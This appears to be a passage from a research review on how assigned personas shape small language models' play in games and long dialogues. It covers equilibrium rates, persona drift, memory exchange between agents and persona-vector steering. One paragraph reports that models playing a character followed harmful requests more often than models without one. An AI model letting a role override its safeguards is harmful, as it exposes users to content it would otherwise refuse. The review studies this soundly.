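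They measured how often the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Everyone choosing the green action was an equilibrium in 41 of the 53 scenarios, and everyone choosing the alternative was an equilibrium in the other 12. In a debt crisis, for example, the industrialist earned 9.5 to 15 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others did.

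The experiment crossed two conditions. Agents either had a description of their role or did not, and they either saw all the payoffs or had to infer them from a story. Each combination of model and condition covered 205 games in the green scenarios and 60 in the harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in equilibrium.

| Model and scenario | Role, payoffs hidden | Role, payoffs shown | No role, payoffs hidden | No role, payoffs shown |
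|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, green | 95.6 | 97.6 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, green | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral 7B, green | 100.0 | 90.2 | 98.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, green (comparison) | 89.3 | 74.6 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful | 6.7 | 0 | 6.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B, harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, harmful (comparison) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 |

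When the payoffs were shown, adding roles cut Qwen 2.5 7B's equilibrium rate in the harmful scenarios from 65 per cent to 0. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that identity can override explicit incentives. Results from the other two small models can't support this conclusion, because those models never reached equilibrium in the harmful scenarios even without roles.

A rate of 0 can also result from one agent never following the payoffs, even if the other three always do, because the group reaches equilibrium only when all four choose the equilibrium action. If each agent independently chooses that action 90 per cent of the time, the group reaches equilibrium in about 66 per cent of games (0.9⁴).

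Other figures from the experiment suggest that agents with roles did respond to incentives. In the harmful scenarios with hidden payoffs, all four agents chose green in 28 per cent of games for Qwen 2.5 7B, 45 per cent for Llama and 58 per cent for Mistral. When the payoffs were shown, this fell to zero for all three models, so at least one agent in every game did not choose green. In a printed example, Qwen 2.5 7B plays the industrialist and pollutes because doing so earns 15 or 14 points.

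The activist may have prevented the harmful equilibrium, since one activist who campaigns regardless of the payoffs is enough to do so. The activist could either campaign or not, and its role description included the line "Campaigning consumes resources but can shift policy; silence risks losing momentum". Choice rates for each role would show whether this happened.

In the comparison without roles, the prompt removed the character but also told each agent that it was a player in a strategic game and should choose the best response to the others' expected actions. It also named the Nash equilibrium. The study therefore compares a role with an instruction to find the equilibrium, and some of the 65-point difference may come from the instruction.

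Even then, the models did not simply follow the payoffs. An agent that followed them would also reach equilibrium in the green scenarios, but Qwen 2.5 7B's rate there fell from 95.6 to 52.7 per cent when agents without roles saw the payoffs. Perhaps the strategic language pushed the agents towards choices that looked selfish. This is hard to check because the published counts include no game in which all four agents chose the harmful action, even where Qwen reached equilibrium. For the analysis of equilibrium types, Manoranjan and Gaikwad counted every equilibrium in a harmful scenario as harmful.

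The study also tested several wordings of the roles, from a bare label to an extreme stereotype. The different wordings produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 distinct outcomes per scenario. This may reflect sensitivity to wording, but the study gives no baseline for how much outcomes vary across repeated runs of one wording. One version told agents to maximise their payoff and use the role only for style. The study does not report that version's equilibrium rate separately, which would have been the most direct test of whether an instruction can override a role.

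### Instructions to play in a style

The most direct roles describe a way of playing. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *LUDOBENCH*, tested four of them in Ludo, where players roll a die to move four pieces round a board. Landing on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to its base, unless it is on a safe square. They built 480 positions, most of which present a particular choice, such as whether to capture a piece or move to safety. Six models chose a move in each position with no role and in each of the four roles (aggressive, greedy, safe and unforgiving).

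A score of 1 meant that a model's play matched its role perfectly. Most scores were between 0.3 and 0.5. The two exceptions were Qwen 2.5 7B as an aggressive player (0.93) and the commercial model Qwen-Plus as a greedy one (0.83). Jain and Kumar suggest that the greedy role generally worked best because it names a concrete goal, advancing pieces towards home.

The underlying rates are less flattering. The table shows how often a model captured a piece when it could have moved to a safe square instead. It includes Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is undisclosed, for comparison.

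| Role | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 34% | 66% |
| Aggressive | 71% | 14% | 84% |
| Greedy | 80% | 17% | 75% |
| Safe | 63% | 11% | 88% |
| Unforgiving | 39% | 17% | 72% |

Jain and Kumar highlight that Claude captured more often when told to play safely, 88 per cent of the time instead of 66 with no role. But its capture rate rose under all four roles, while Gemma's fell under all four, including the aggressive one. In both models, having any role seems to have mattered more than which role it was. The aggressive and safe roles differed by only 3 or 4 points, which is well within the noise for 40 positions.

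If an experiment compares a role only with no role, any difference in play could come from the longer prompt rather than the character. Adding a condition with an irrelevant role, such as a player who likes gardening, would separate the two effects. So would comparing opposite roles with each other.

Qwen 2.5 7B's score of 0.93 deserves little weight. Without a role, the model made illegal moves in about 40 per cent of all positions and 55 per cent of those in the table. The capture rates cover only legal moves, so the model's 61 per cent without a role is based on about 18 positions and has a standard error of 11 or 12 points. The aggressive role raised the rate to 71 per cent, an increase smaller than the standard error. The greedy role raised it even more, even though that role ranks advancing above capturing.

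These effects may be weak because the models misread the board. The prompt gave positions as numbers and didn't list the legal moves. Suppose a model has pieces on squares 43 and 41 and rolls a 6. It has to work out that the first piece would land on 49, where an opponent stands, and the second on 47, which is on the list of safe squares. A model that gets this wrong can't follow an instruction to play safely. A program that chose legal moves at random captured in 63 per cent of these positions, close to the rates of Qwen and Claude without a role.

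The chess study *Do Prompted Strategic Personas Influence Decision Making in Large Language Models?* removes part of this difficulty by listing the legal moves in the prompt. It presents 199 positions under four prompts: neutral, aggressive, defensive and "beginner materialist" (a novice who cares mainly about winning pieces). Using separate positions also keeps an early move from affecting all the later ones, as it would in a full game.

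The aggressive prompt led to the same move as the neutral one in 26 per cent of cases, the defensive prompt in 17 per cent and the materialist prompt in 29.5 per cent. Some of the changes may be due to sampling, since a model that samples its answers can choose different moves for the same prompt. If it were equally likely to choose any of four good moves, two runs of the neutral prompt would match only 25 per cent of the time. The abstract gives no match rate for repeated neutral runs, so the share of changes due to the roles is unknown. It also omits the model's name and size, so it is unclear whether the result applies to small models.

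The moves are better evidence of a role effect, because they changed in the expected direction in at least one case. The aggressive prompt scored highest on the measure of attacking play, though its moves were less accurate than the neutral prompt's. The defensive prompt produced the best moves, and a simple chess program rated 70.5 per cent of them good or best. A role can therefore change how well a model plays as well as its style, and a study that looks only at results could confuse the two.

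### The same task in a different story

If a role changes play only when the model connects it to an available action, then the story around the task should matter too, because it suggests what people normally do in that situation. Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *The Story Shapes the Agent* by telling one investigation task as three stories. The agent investigated a disease outbreak, a computer fault or a diamond theft. Each version had four stages, six locations and the same four types of action: read a document, talk to someone, run a test or move.

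The models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4o. These are large models, so the results are only a point of comparison for small ones. Each model played ten personas in seven scenarios per story, three times each, for a total of 1,890 sessions. The personas described ways of learning, such as reading carefully or preferring conversation.

Agents talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the theft story. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in these three actions as the persona did. Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "narrative priors" and suggest they come from associations in the training texts, where doctors consult people and detectives examine evidence.

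The tendencies do not look like sensible adaptation. Talking more in the disease story went with lower success in two of the three models, as did testing more in the theft story. Only the extra reading in the computer story went with higher success. The computer story had five people to talk to and the other two had seven, but that difference is too small to explain why talking made up 6 per cent of actions in the computer story and 29 per cent in the disease story.

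Personas still had large effects within a story. In one case, success rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent depending on the persona. But the pattern of behaviour did not carry over from one story to another. A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one story identified them correctly in another 10.4 per cent of the time, where chance would be 10 per cent.

Some personas did carry over, and Wang and colleagues measured this with a consistency index. They recorded 16 features of behaviour for each persona, such as the share of actions spent talking. They then expressed each feature relative to the other personas in the same story:

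z = (persona's average − average of all personas) / standard deviation across personas

The index is the correlation between a persona's 16 z-scores in one story and its 16 in another, averaged over the three pairs of stories. A persona that talks unusually often and moves unusually rarely in every story scores close to 1, while one whose habits change with each story scores around 0 or below. The persona that preferred conversation scored highest, at 0.44, and the one that focused on the big picture scored lowest, at −0.13.

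Wang and colleagues' explanation is that some personas have "behavioural anchors", descriptions that correspond directly to an action. For example, "prefers learning through conversation" corresponds to talking, while "high-level thinking" matches none of the available actions. The number of anchors accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in the consistency index (R² = 0.65).

That figure is weaker support than it appears, because the researchers counted anchors in the personas' behaviour rather than in their descriptions. A feature counted as an anchor if it was at least 0.3 standard deviations from the average in the same direction in all three stories. The consistency index also rises when features deviate in the same direction across stories, so the two measures are bound to be related. When the researchers counted action words in the descriptions instead, the count did not significantly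 predict which personas would be recognisable in a new story. The correlations of 0.38 to 0.55 could still reflect a real effect, because ten personas are too few to detect one of that size reliably.

Their rewriting experiment is better evidence. They replaced "conversation" and "discussion" in the conversational persona with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". In new runs with GPT-4o, the consistency index fell from 0.22 to 0.01. A similar rewrite of a persona who examines every available source lowered its index from 0.86 to 0.37. Both drops were statistically significant. But the new text was much more obscure, so the indices may have fallen because it was harder for the model to interpret. A plain rewrite without action words, such as "values other people's views", would have been a fairer test.

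The story still influenced GPT-4o's actions when researchers explicitly told it to devote at least 60 per cent of them to reading, talking or testing. The requested action became more common in eight of nine cases, but its share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories.

Small models also react to stories, though not uniformly. Qwen 2.5 7B played far more steadily in Lore and Heydari's team setting than in their neutral one. But Jain and Kumar found little effect in small models when they added a line to the Ludo prompt about an opponent's earlier capture and left the board unchanged. Qwen 2.5 7B never changed its move, Gemma 3 12B changed it in 3 per cent of cases, and Qwen-Plus changed it in 33 per cent. The small models may have been focused on the board, or they may not have understood why the extra line mattered.

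### When a role reaches the moves

Most of these results fit the explanation that a role changes play when its description points to an action the player can take and the model can tell which option that is. The activist's description mentions campaigning, which is one of the activist's two options. For the car salesman, the model has to connect greed to a decision to steal, and it may cooperate by default instead. The PERIL questionnaire supplies that connection by asking the character about situations in the game.

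A clear instruction wasn't enough in Ludo. The prompt for the greedy role said that "getting pieces to the finish is more important than capturing opponents". In positions where Gemma 3 12B could either finish a piece or capture an opponent's, it captured in every legal answer, both with this role and without any. It may not have recognised the finishing move, or its preference for capturing may have been too strong for the prompt to change. Showing the model which piece would finish and which would capture would distinguish these explanations.

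The explanation has exceptions. In the investigation games, the quick and intuitive learner had the second most consistent behaviour, although its description contained no action words. The persona who examines every source had four action words in its description but ranked ninth out of ten, apparently because the description pointed to every action equally. Consistency may depend on whether a description favours one option over the others. A description can do this without naming any action, by mentioning a general habit such as moving on quickly.

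None of these studies took a small model and varied only how directly its role mentions an action, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. The characters from Split or Steal would make a good test. One version of the car salesman could keep his life story, a second could add that he steals whenever he expects the other player to split, and a third could replace his greed with an interest in football. Each version would need many runs against scripted opponents that sometimes steal and later return to splitting. If the explanation is right, the second version should lower the rate of cooperation after mutual splitting much more than the first, and the third should play like a model with no role.

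## How personas form, last and fade during interaction

An experimenter usually assigns a role once, at the top of the prompt. Each later turn adds text to the model's context, and the model bases its next reply on that text as well as the role. The added text can lead identical agents to develop different profiles, and it can weaken an assigned profile.

### Identical agents that drift apart

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions*, tested whether profiles can form without assigned roles. They placed ten agents at random on a 50 by 50 grid. All ran on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7, and only their names and positions differed. In each of 100 steps, an agent wrote a message to any agents within five squares, summarised its situation, and then moved one square or stayed where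 it was. Each new summary replaced the previous one and was the agent's only memory.

"Personality" in this study means an agent's type on a 93-question Myers-Briggs test. The type combines the agent's stronger side on each of four scales (extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, judging or perceiving). At the start, nine agents were INFJ and one was INTJ. After 100 steps, every agent had a different type from the one it started with. Four were ISTJ, three were ENTJ, and the others were ESFJ, ESTJ and ISFJ. Takata and colleagues conclude that individuality can emerge through interaction.

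The types may exaggerate the change. The agents started near the midpoint on three of the four scales, so a few different answers could change a letter of an agent's type. On the fourth scale, all ten were on the judging side both before and after. The differences probably come from the text in the agents' memories rather than sampling noise, because eight agents gave identical answers to all 93 questions at the start. But a memory about exploring a cave could change some answers without giving the agent a lasting disposition. The researchers tested the agents only at the start and the end, so the results don't show whether an agent would have had the same type ten steps earlier.

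The shift away from INFJ also occurred without conversation. The researchers repeated the simulation ten times at each of several message ranges, and ENTJ was the most common final type even at a range of zero, where no agent could hear another. Conversation did increase the number of different types.

The agents' movements are better evidence of a difference in behaviour. Agents that had been near others often stayed where they were, while those that had not rarely did. Two agents began to stay put only after they joined a group. Staying put could be a reaction to having company, but one agent met others only in the first step and still stayed put often for the rest of the run. This is consistent with one early meeting having a lasting effect, but only one agent showed the pattern.

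Conversation also made neighbours more alike. Agents began to mention caves, hills and treasure that did not exist on the grid, and these inventions spread through groups. One agent's hashtags passed to its neighbour and later to an agent that joined them.

Live Science's *AI can develop 'personality' spontaneously with minimal prompting, research shows* cites Takata and colleagues' paper but describes a different experiment, from the University of Electro-Communications, based on Maslow's hierarchy of human needs. Takata and colleagues work at the University of Tokyo, and their experiment did not give agents needs to satisfy.

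### Exchanging memories between agents

If an agent's memory holds its persona, moving the memory to another agent should move the persona too. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, using a society of 50 agents. Each agent had a fixed persona prompt, wrote its own memories, and could freely post, send messages or join group chats. The agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters, so the results are only a point of comparison for small models.

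The researchers ran the same world ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. At set times they copied the agents and tested the copies outside the world, so the tests could not influence later events. In all ten worlds, the agents first contacted many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Pairs that recurred in at least five worlds were 2.7 times as common as the agents' general sociability would predict. This recurrence did not appear with other models or other sets of personas.

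For the exchange, Alisch and colleagues added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, whose scores on a battery of 105 personality measures lay about 14 standard deviations outside the range of the ordinary agents. They built two hybrids from each of 20 ordinary agents. One kept its own persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory, and the other kept its own memory but received the authoritarian persona. Either exchange moved the ordinary agent about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian one. Replacing the memory moved it slightly farther than replacing the persona, by about a tenth of that distance.

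The two effects total about 120 per cent, whereas independent effects that added up would total 100. This is only a rough check on a distance across 105 measures, but it suggests that memory and persona overlap. The obvious reason is that the authoritarian agent wrote its own memories, so they probably repeat much of its persona prompt. Alisch and colleagues acknowledge that the two are coupled. The exchange therefore shows that memory can carry a persona, but not that experience created it. The ten worlds contain copies of the same agent with identical persona prompts but different histories. Exchanging memories between two such copies would be a cleaner test because it would isolate the effect of experience.

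The researchers also swapped two agents' memories and conversation histories, then restarted the world. Each agent behaved like the other from its next turn. This shows that memories and histories affect behaviour as well as test scores, but the agents may just have continued the conversations in their context. All 20 hybrid pairs also share one extreme donor, and an ordinary agent's memories might have much less influence.

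### A role over 100 rounds

The effect of an assigned role on a model can also fade. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Persistent Personas?*, using dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Three of their seven models were small (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and Llama-Nemotron 8B). The others were three larger models from the same families and the commercial Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt assigned each model one of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat, or no character.

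Each character took part in two kinds of dialogue. In persona-directed dialogues, a user interviewed the character with questions like "What is your favorite book or author?" In goal-oriented dialogues, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers cut every dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, starting before the conversation began, then asked the same test questions after each partial dialogue and compared the answers. The test questions never became part of the dialogue, so earlier tests could not affect the model's later behaviour.

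A judge model scored how well each reply in the dialogues matched the character's knowledge and style, and whether it stayed in character. All three scores fell as the dialogues went on, and fell further in goal-oriented ones. The models' Big Five profiles moved away from the characters' known traits and towards those the models showed when playing no character. Words and phrases typical of the character also became rarer, while those typical of the default assistant became more common. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the character from the assistant had fallen by 41 per cent.

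The models thus returned to their default profiles as the role faded, rather than becoming erratic. This had some benefits. Models with a character initially followed harmful requests more often than models without one, but the gap narrowed as the dialogue went on. Models with a character were also generally worse at following instructions. A researcher who looked only at task performance could therefore mistake the loss of the role for an improvement in the model.

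Larger models lost less of the role between the first and last rounds, though even the largest lost a significant amount. The problem should therefore be worst in small models. The longest dialogue filled at most about three-quarters of any model's context window, so none of the models ran out of space.

The one exception to this contrast was test questions about the character's own background or expertise, where answers got worse at about the same rate in both kinds of dialogue. The judge's ratings may also be unreliable, but they agreed reasonably well with one researcher's on 250 ratings (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

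### Steady self-reports and fading conduct

The Big Five scores in that study drifted, but Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Personas* that self-reports barely changed during a conversation. They tested seven models, none of them small (the smallest was Llama 3.3 70B). The personas were people with high, moderate or low levels of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) characteristics, and a fourth condition assigned no persona.

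In 3,473 separate conversations, a model wrote about a workday in the first person and completed a 12-question ADHD self-report scored from 0 to 36. Three language models then rated the text on a matching scale with the same range, without seeing the persona. In another 1,370 conversations, the model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that asked simple questions, and the researchers took both measurements after turns 6, 12 and 18.

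| Persona | Self-report, single text | Outside rating, single text | Change in outside rating, turn 6 to 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 | −3.5 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 | −2.4 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| None | 14.7 | 2.2 | +0.4 |

Self-reports for the three personas changed by at most 0.2 points over the same 12 turns, so a researcher who relied on them would have concluded that the personas had not faded. Self-reports also differed from behaviour when the models had no persona (last row). The models' self-reports showed a moderate level of ADHD characteristics, but their writing showed almost none.

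The fall in the outside ratings may understate the change, because the raters scored the whole conversation up to that point. If they averaged over the turns, a fall of 3.5 points means that the last 12 turns scored about 5 points lower than the first six. On the other hand, the partner's questions may have moved on to subjects that offered fewer chances to seem forgetful or restless. The raters also agreed less as the conversations grew longer, with their intraclass correlation falling from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. For the high persona, GPT 5.1's rating fell by 5.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by only 1.6.

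Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also found that, in the single texts, the persona accounted for 92.3 per cent of the variation in self-reports and 89.5 per cent in outside ratings. The choice of model accounted for 0.3 and 2.6 per cent respectively, and the wording of the prompt for less than 1 per cent of either. Default profiles could still matter, because the personas ranged from almost no symptoms to severe ones, and a range that wide would make most differences between models look small.

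### Why a growing context weakens a role

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the effect of the persona description. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. A language model uses its context through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight and combines information from the tokens in proportion. The weights come from scores, by the same kind of formula that turns scores into the probabilities of the next token, so they always add up to 1. Suppose the role description has m tokens, the rest of the context has n, and each role token scores s points higher than each of the others. The role's share of the total weight is then:

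share = m·eˢ / (m·eˢ + n)

A 100-token role description with a 4-point advantage gets 85 per cent of the attention weight when the rest of the context is 1,000 tokens long. Its share drops to 35 per cent at 10,000 tokens and 8 per cent at 60,000, about the length of the longest dialogue with Llama-Nemotron 8B. The description is still there in full, but the weight is spread over far more text. These figures only illustrate the direction of the effect, because real models combine many sets of attention weights and training can increase the weight on the system prompt.

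The content of the added text must matter as well as dilution, because goal-oriented dialogues still eroded the role faster after Luz de Araujo and colleagues adjusted for their length in tokens. In an interview, each answer in character adds an example of how the character talks, so the context keeps restating the role. A shortbread recipe gives the character little to express. If the model writes it mostly in its default style, the recipe becomes an example of that style for later replies to follow, and those replies add more examples. The memory exchange fits this account, because the agents' own earlier writing influenced them about as much as their persona prompts did.

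The same formula may explain why a self-report can stay steady while behaviour fades. A question about forgetfulness closely matches the line about forgetfulness in the role description, which should raise the score of those tokens. With an advantage of 6 points instead of 4, the role's share at 60,000 tokens would be 40 per cent instead of 8. A question about the weekend would not raise the score in this way. *Persistent Personas?* may have found drifting traits because its dialogues were much longer, some of its models were much smaller, and a description of a fictional character does not list the answers to a Big Five interview.

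In a repeated game, how much a role fades should depend on the format. A log of 15 moves adds very little text, so the role should fade little. Messages before every move add much more text, most of it about the task rather than the character. Two changes to the prompt would help separate the possible causes. Repeating the role description before each move should restore the role if dilution is the cause. Removing the model's own earlier messages, while keeping the record of moves, should work better if the model is imitating itself. These tests matter more for small models, since Tosato and colleagues found that conversation history made questionnaire answers more variable only in the smaller models.

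### Traits that are costly or contested

Unlike those dialogues, the benchmark *MafiaPersona* gives models a reason to hide their personas. Seven agents with different psychological personas play Mafia, and an agent that reveals its trait in speech is less likely to survive. Mini-Mafia, by comparison, gave its players secret roles but no personalities.

A highly neurotic persona still made agents more nervous in all five model families tested, by 1.8 to 4.1 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, even the smallest effect would put about 96 per cent of the neurotic agents above the comparison group's average. The families came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and xAI, but the abstract does not give the models' sizes, so the result may not apply to small models.

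Nervousness seems to have been an unusually clear case. The researchers' advance predictions matched the results in 65.7 per cent of the 102 combinations of persona and measure. Two independent methods of identifying an agent's persona agreed only 26.7 per cent of the time, when chance would give 20 per cent. Some traits were present in the reasoning the agents wrote before speaking but missing from what they said. This differs from the fading in long dialogues, where the model's replies come to resemble its default profile. A study that records only speech could not distinguish the two.

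Open disagreement seems to strengthen a persona, while a survival penalty seems to weaken it. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) had four models argue in the voice of eight political personas, from far left to far right. The models replied either to a post from an online debating forum or to a comment arguing against it. Their replies to the opposing comments followed the persona's ideology more strongly and were more often extreme. Behaviour also depended more on the persona than on which model was used.

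Olejnik calls these models small, but his limit is 30 billion parameters. Three of them have 24 to 30 billion, and Google has not disclosed the size of the fourth, Gemini Nano. The personas were also designed to be very different, so they were likely to matter more than the choice of model, as in *Stable Personas*.

The finding about opposition depends partly on how the study defines adherence:

adherence score = 0.6 × match with the ideology + 0.3 × rhetorical intensity + 0.1 × presence of typical cues

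A reply that makes the same political point more heatedly gets a higher score. People and models may write more heatedly when they answer an opponent, so a rise in the score does not by itself show that the model kept closer to the persona's views. Another reason for caution is that the judge was one of the four models being tested. Each reply stood alone, so the study shows how a persona responds to one challenge, not whether it would last through a long argument. Still, the rise makes sense if content matters as well as length, because a political counter-argument brings up the views that the persona prompt describes, much as an interview question does, while a request for a recipe leads away from them.

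### Agents that take the other's role

A model can also lose its role by adopting someone else's. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2025), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had two copies of a model play a prison guard and a prisoner. The guard had to keep order, and the prisoner tried either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard was abusive, respectful or given no personality, and the prisoner was rebellious, peaceful or given no personality. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine.

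The researchers analysed 1,600 of the 2,400 conversations produced by six models. They excluded all 800 from Mixtral and Mistral because most had failed. In the preprint of the same title, Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024) defined a failure as a conversation in which an agent spoke out of turn or switched roles, for instance when a prisoner began to speak as the guard. Going off topic did not count as failure. The preprint covers five of the six models, with 400 conversations each.

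| Model | Released sizes (parameters) | Failed conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Command-r | 35 billion | 6 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 billion | 53 (13.3%) |
| Orca 2 | 7 and 13 billion | 148 (37.0%) |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 291 (72.8%) |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 362 (90.5%) |

The 800 excluded conversations therefore included 147 that had worked. Mixtral failed about twice as often as the much smaller Orca 2, so size doesn't explain the pattern. Mixtral and Mistral come from the same company, so they may share a weakness from training, or the experiment's prompt format may have suited neither.

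FBK Magazine's *I Want to Break Free!* (2026), published by the institute where several of the researchers work, calls this role switching "persona-drift". The term usually covers any departure from an assigned persona during a conversation, but gradually returning to a default profile is a different failure from switching to another agent's role. A guard who becomes a polite assistant is no longer influenced by its prompt, while one who asks to be released has mixed up the two speakers. A longer or more vivid description of the guard's personality might not prevent that mix-up.

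Among the models that kept their roles, a guard with an abusive personality cut the prisoner's chances of success by 91 per cent and raised the toxicity of the conversation by 25 per cent, according to FBK Magazine, while a respectful guard lowered toxicity by 12 per cent. Some toxic language appeared even when neither agent had an assigned personality. The researchers found no sign that one agent's hostility led to hostility from the other, which suggests that the initial prompts mattered more than the exchange. But with only 19 messages per conversation, a statistical test could easily miss such a reaction.

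Prisoners did not always act on their assigned goals, either. In the preprint, when the goal was to escape, Llama 3's prisoner made no attempt to persuade the guard in 90.9 per cent of conversations. Campedelli and colleagues suggest that the agents implicitly recognised that they were unlikely to succeed. Safety training that discourages a model from arguing for an escape could also explain this. A conversation can therefore pass the check for role switching even if the prisoner never does what its prompt asks.

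Role switching would be harder to notice in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because a valid move looks the same whoever makes it. A model that plays tit-for-tat but confuses its own moves with the opponent's would repeat its own last move. Its cooperation rates after mutual cooperation, only the opponent defecting, only the model defecting, and mutual defection would change from 1, 0, 1, 0 to 1, 1, 0, 0, and a researcher would record a different persona. Asking the model during the game which moves were its own would catch the mistake.

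## Persona directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a trait in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, and change it there without changing the prompt. One reason to do so, according to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), is that prompting alone does not reveal which behaviours a model expresses, hides or resists. The usual tool is a persona vector, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a trait.

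### Building a persona vector

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5 7B. Another model wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity and helping co-workers. Qwen answered each one under five prompts that encouraged altruism and five that encouraged self-interest. GPT-4.1-mini then rated the altruism of every answer from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept a pair of answers only if the altruistic prompt produced a rating of at least 50 and the selfish prompt a rating below 50. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each answer and calculated the mean difference at each layer:

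x = (1/n) Σ(Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here n is the number of pairs kept, and Pᵢ and Nᵢ are the average activations for the altruistic and selfish answers in pair i. Real activations contain thousands of numbers per token, but two are enough for an invented example.

| Dilemma | Altruistic prompt | Selfish prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending a car | rating 90, (4, 3) | rating 20, (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Giving to charity | rating 80, (6, 3) | rating 10, (2, 0) | (4, 3) |
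| Covering a shift | rating 40, (3, 1) | rating 30, (2, 1) | dropped |

The persona vector is the average of (2, 1) and (4, 3), which is (3, 2). Both answers in a pair are about the same dilemma, so the subtraction removes most of what the activations encode about cars or charities. The subtraction also keeps anything that regularly differs between the two kinds of answer, including tone.

To measure a trait in a new answer, researchers multiply its activations by the vector, number by number, and add the results. An answer at (1, 1) scores 1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 5. To change the trait, they add a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes:

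a′ = a + βx

The average selfish answer in the example is at (2, 1). Setting β to 1 moves it to (5, 3), the average altruistic answer. Setting β to 3 moves it to (11, 7), far beyond any answer used to build the vector. Strong steering can therefore put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce.

The filter matters because a vector built from weak contrasts mixes the trait with noise. Sun and Zhang's rule would accept a pair rated 50 and 49. *The Assistant Axis*, which applied a similar method to 240 traits in larger models, kept a trait only if at least ten pairs of prompts produced ratings 50 or more points apart.

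### Steering one small model through six games

Sun and Zhang tested the altruism vector in six games. They chose layer 20 of Qwen's 28 because the vector's effects there were stable and easy to interpret. Three of the games were the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a single-round prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, the model decides how much of $100 to send to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some of it. In the overfishing game, two players take fish from a lake whose stock collapses if they take more than 100 in total. In the apology game, the model has cost the other player $100 and decides how much compensation to pay.

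Before steering, Sun and Zhang checked whether the vector could detect altruism that came from prompts. Prompts encouraging altruism raised both GPT-4.1-mini's ratings and the scores on the vector. This is a fairly easy test, because they had built the vector from the same kinds of prompts. Without any such prompt, Qwen's answers looked much like its answers to the selfish prompts, so its default profile in these games seems closer to self-interest than to altruism.

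Steering changed the model's choices substantially. In the dictator game, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when β was 3. Offers also rose in the ultimatum and apology games, and cooperation became more common in the prisoner's dilemma. The model's reasons changed too. In the dictator game, the word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer when β was −3 and 0.02 times when β was 3. The word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per answer when β was 3.

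Steering away from altruism had weaker and less regular effects. Gifts fell slightly as β decreased to −2, then rose again at more negative values in the dictator and ultimatum games. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the reverse of altruism inside the model. The weak effect could be explained equally well by the model's default gift of $15, since it can't give much less, but this wouldn't explain why gifts rose under the strongest negative steering. At those strengths, the answers also became less coherent, with reasons that didn't match the choice and occasional switches between English and Chinese, so some of the rise may come from the disruption itself.

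### When words and choices part

In the apology game, raising β from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism ratings but raised the payment by only half. These increases are only loosely comparable, because a payment that starts at $60 cannot triple when the maximum is $100. The forgiveness results are harder to dismiss. Sun and Zhang built a second vector from answers that favoured giving people another chance and answers that favoured caution after a betrayal. They tested it in eight situations, including a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent had just defected and a trust game in which the other player had previously returned nothing.

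Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, the costly punishment game and the partner choice game. In the trust games, the strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step and sent a cautious sum of about $30. The unsteered model was more likely to sympathise with the other player's difficulties and to mention what it could gain by investing. The judge rated the steered model's answers as more forgiving, although that model sent less money.

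A likely reason is that the recipe averages over every token of an answer, and an answer to a moral dilemma consists almost entirely of advice and justification. The vector may therefore capture how forgiving advice sounds better than how a forgiving player acts. Building the vector from moves in games, such as returning to cooperation after a defection, would test this. The forgiveness vector would have looked successful if a judge's ratings of the text had been the only measure. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, also selected the answers used to build the vectors, so its ratings are not independent evidence that the vectors work.

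In the partner game, the model chose between a partner who had shared fairly in eight of ten earlier games and one who had done so in two. Choosing the more reliable partner counts as evidence against forgiveness, but it is also sensible.

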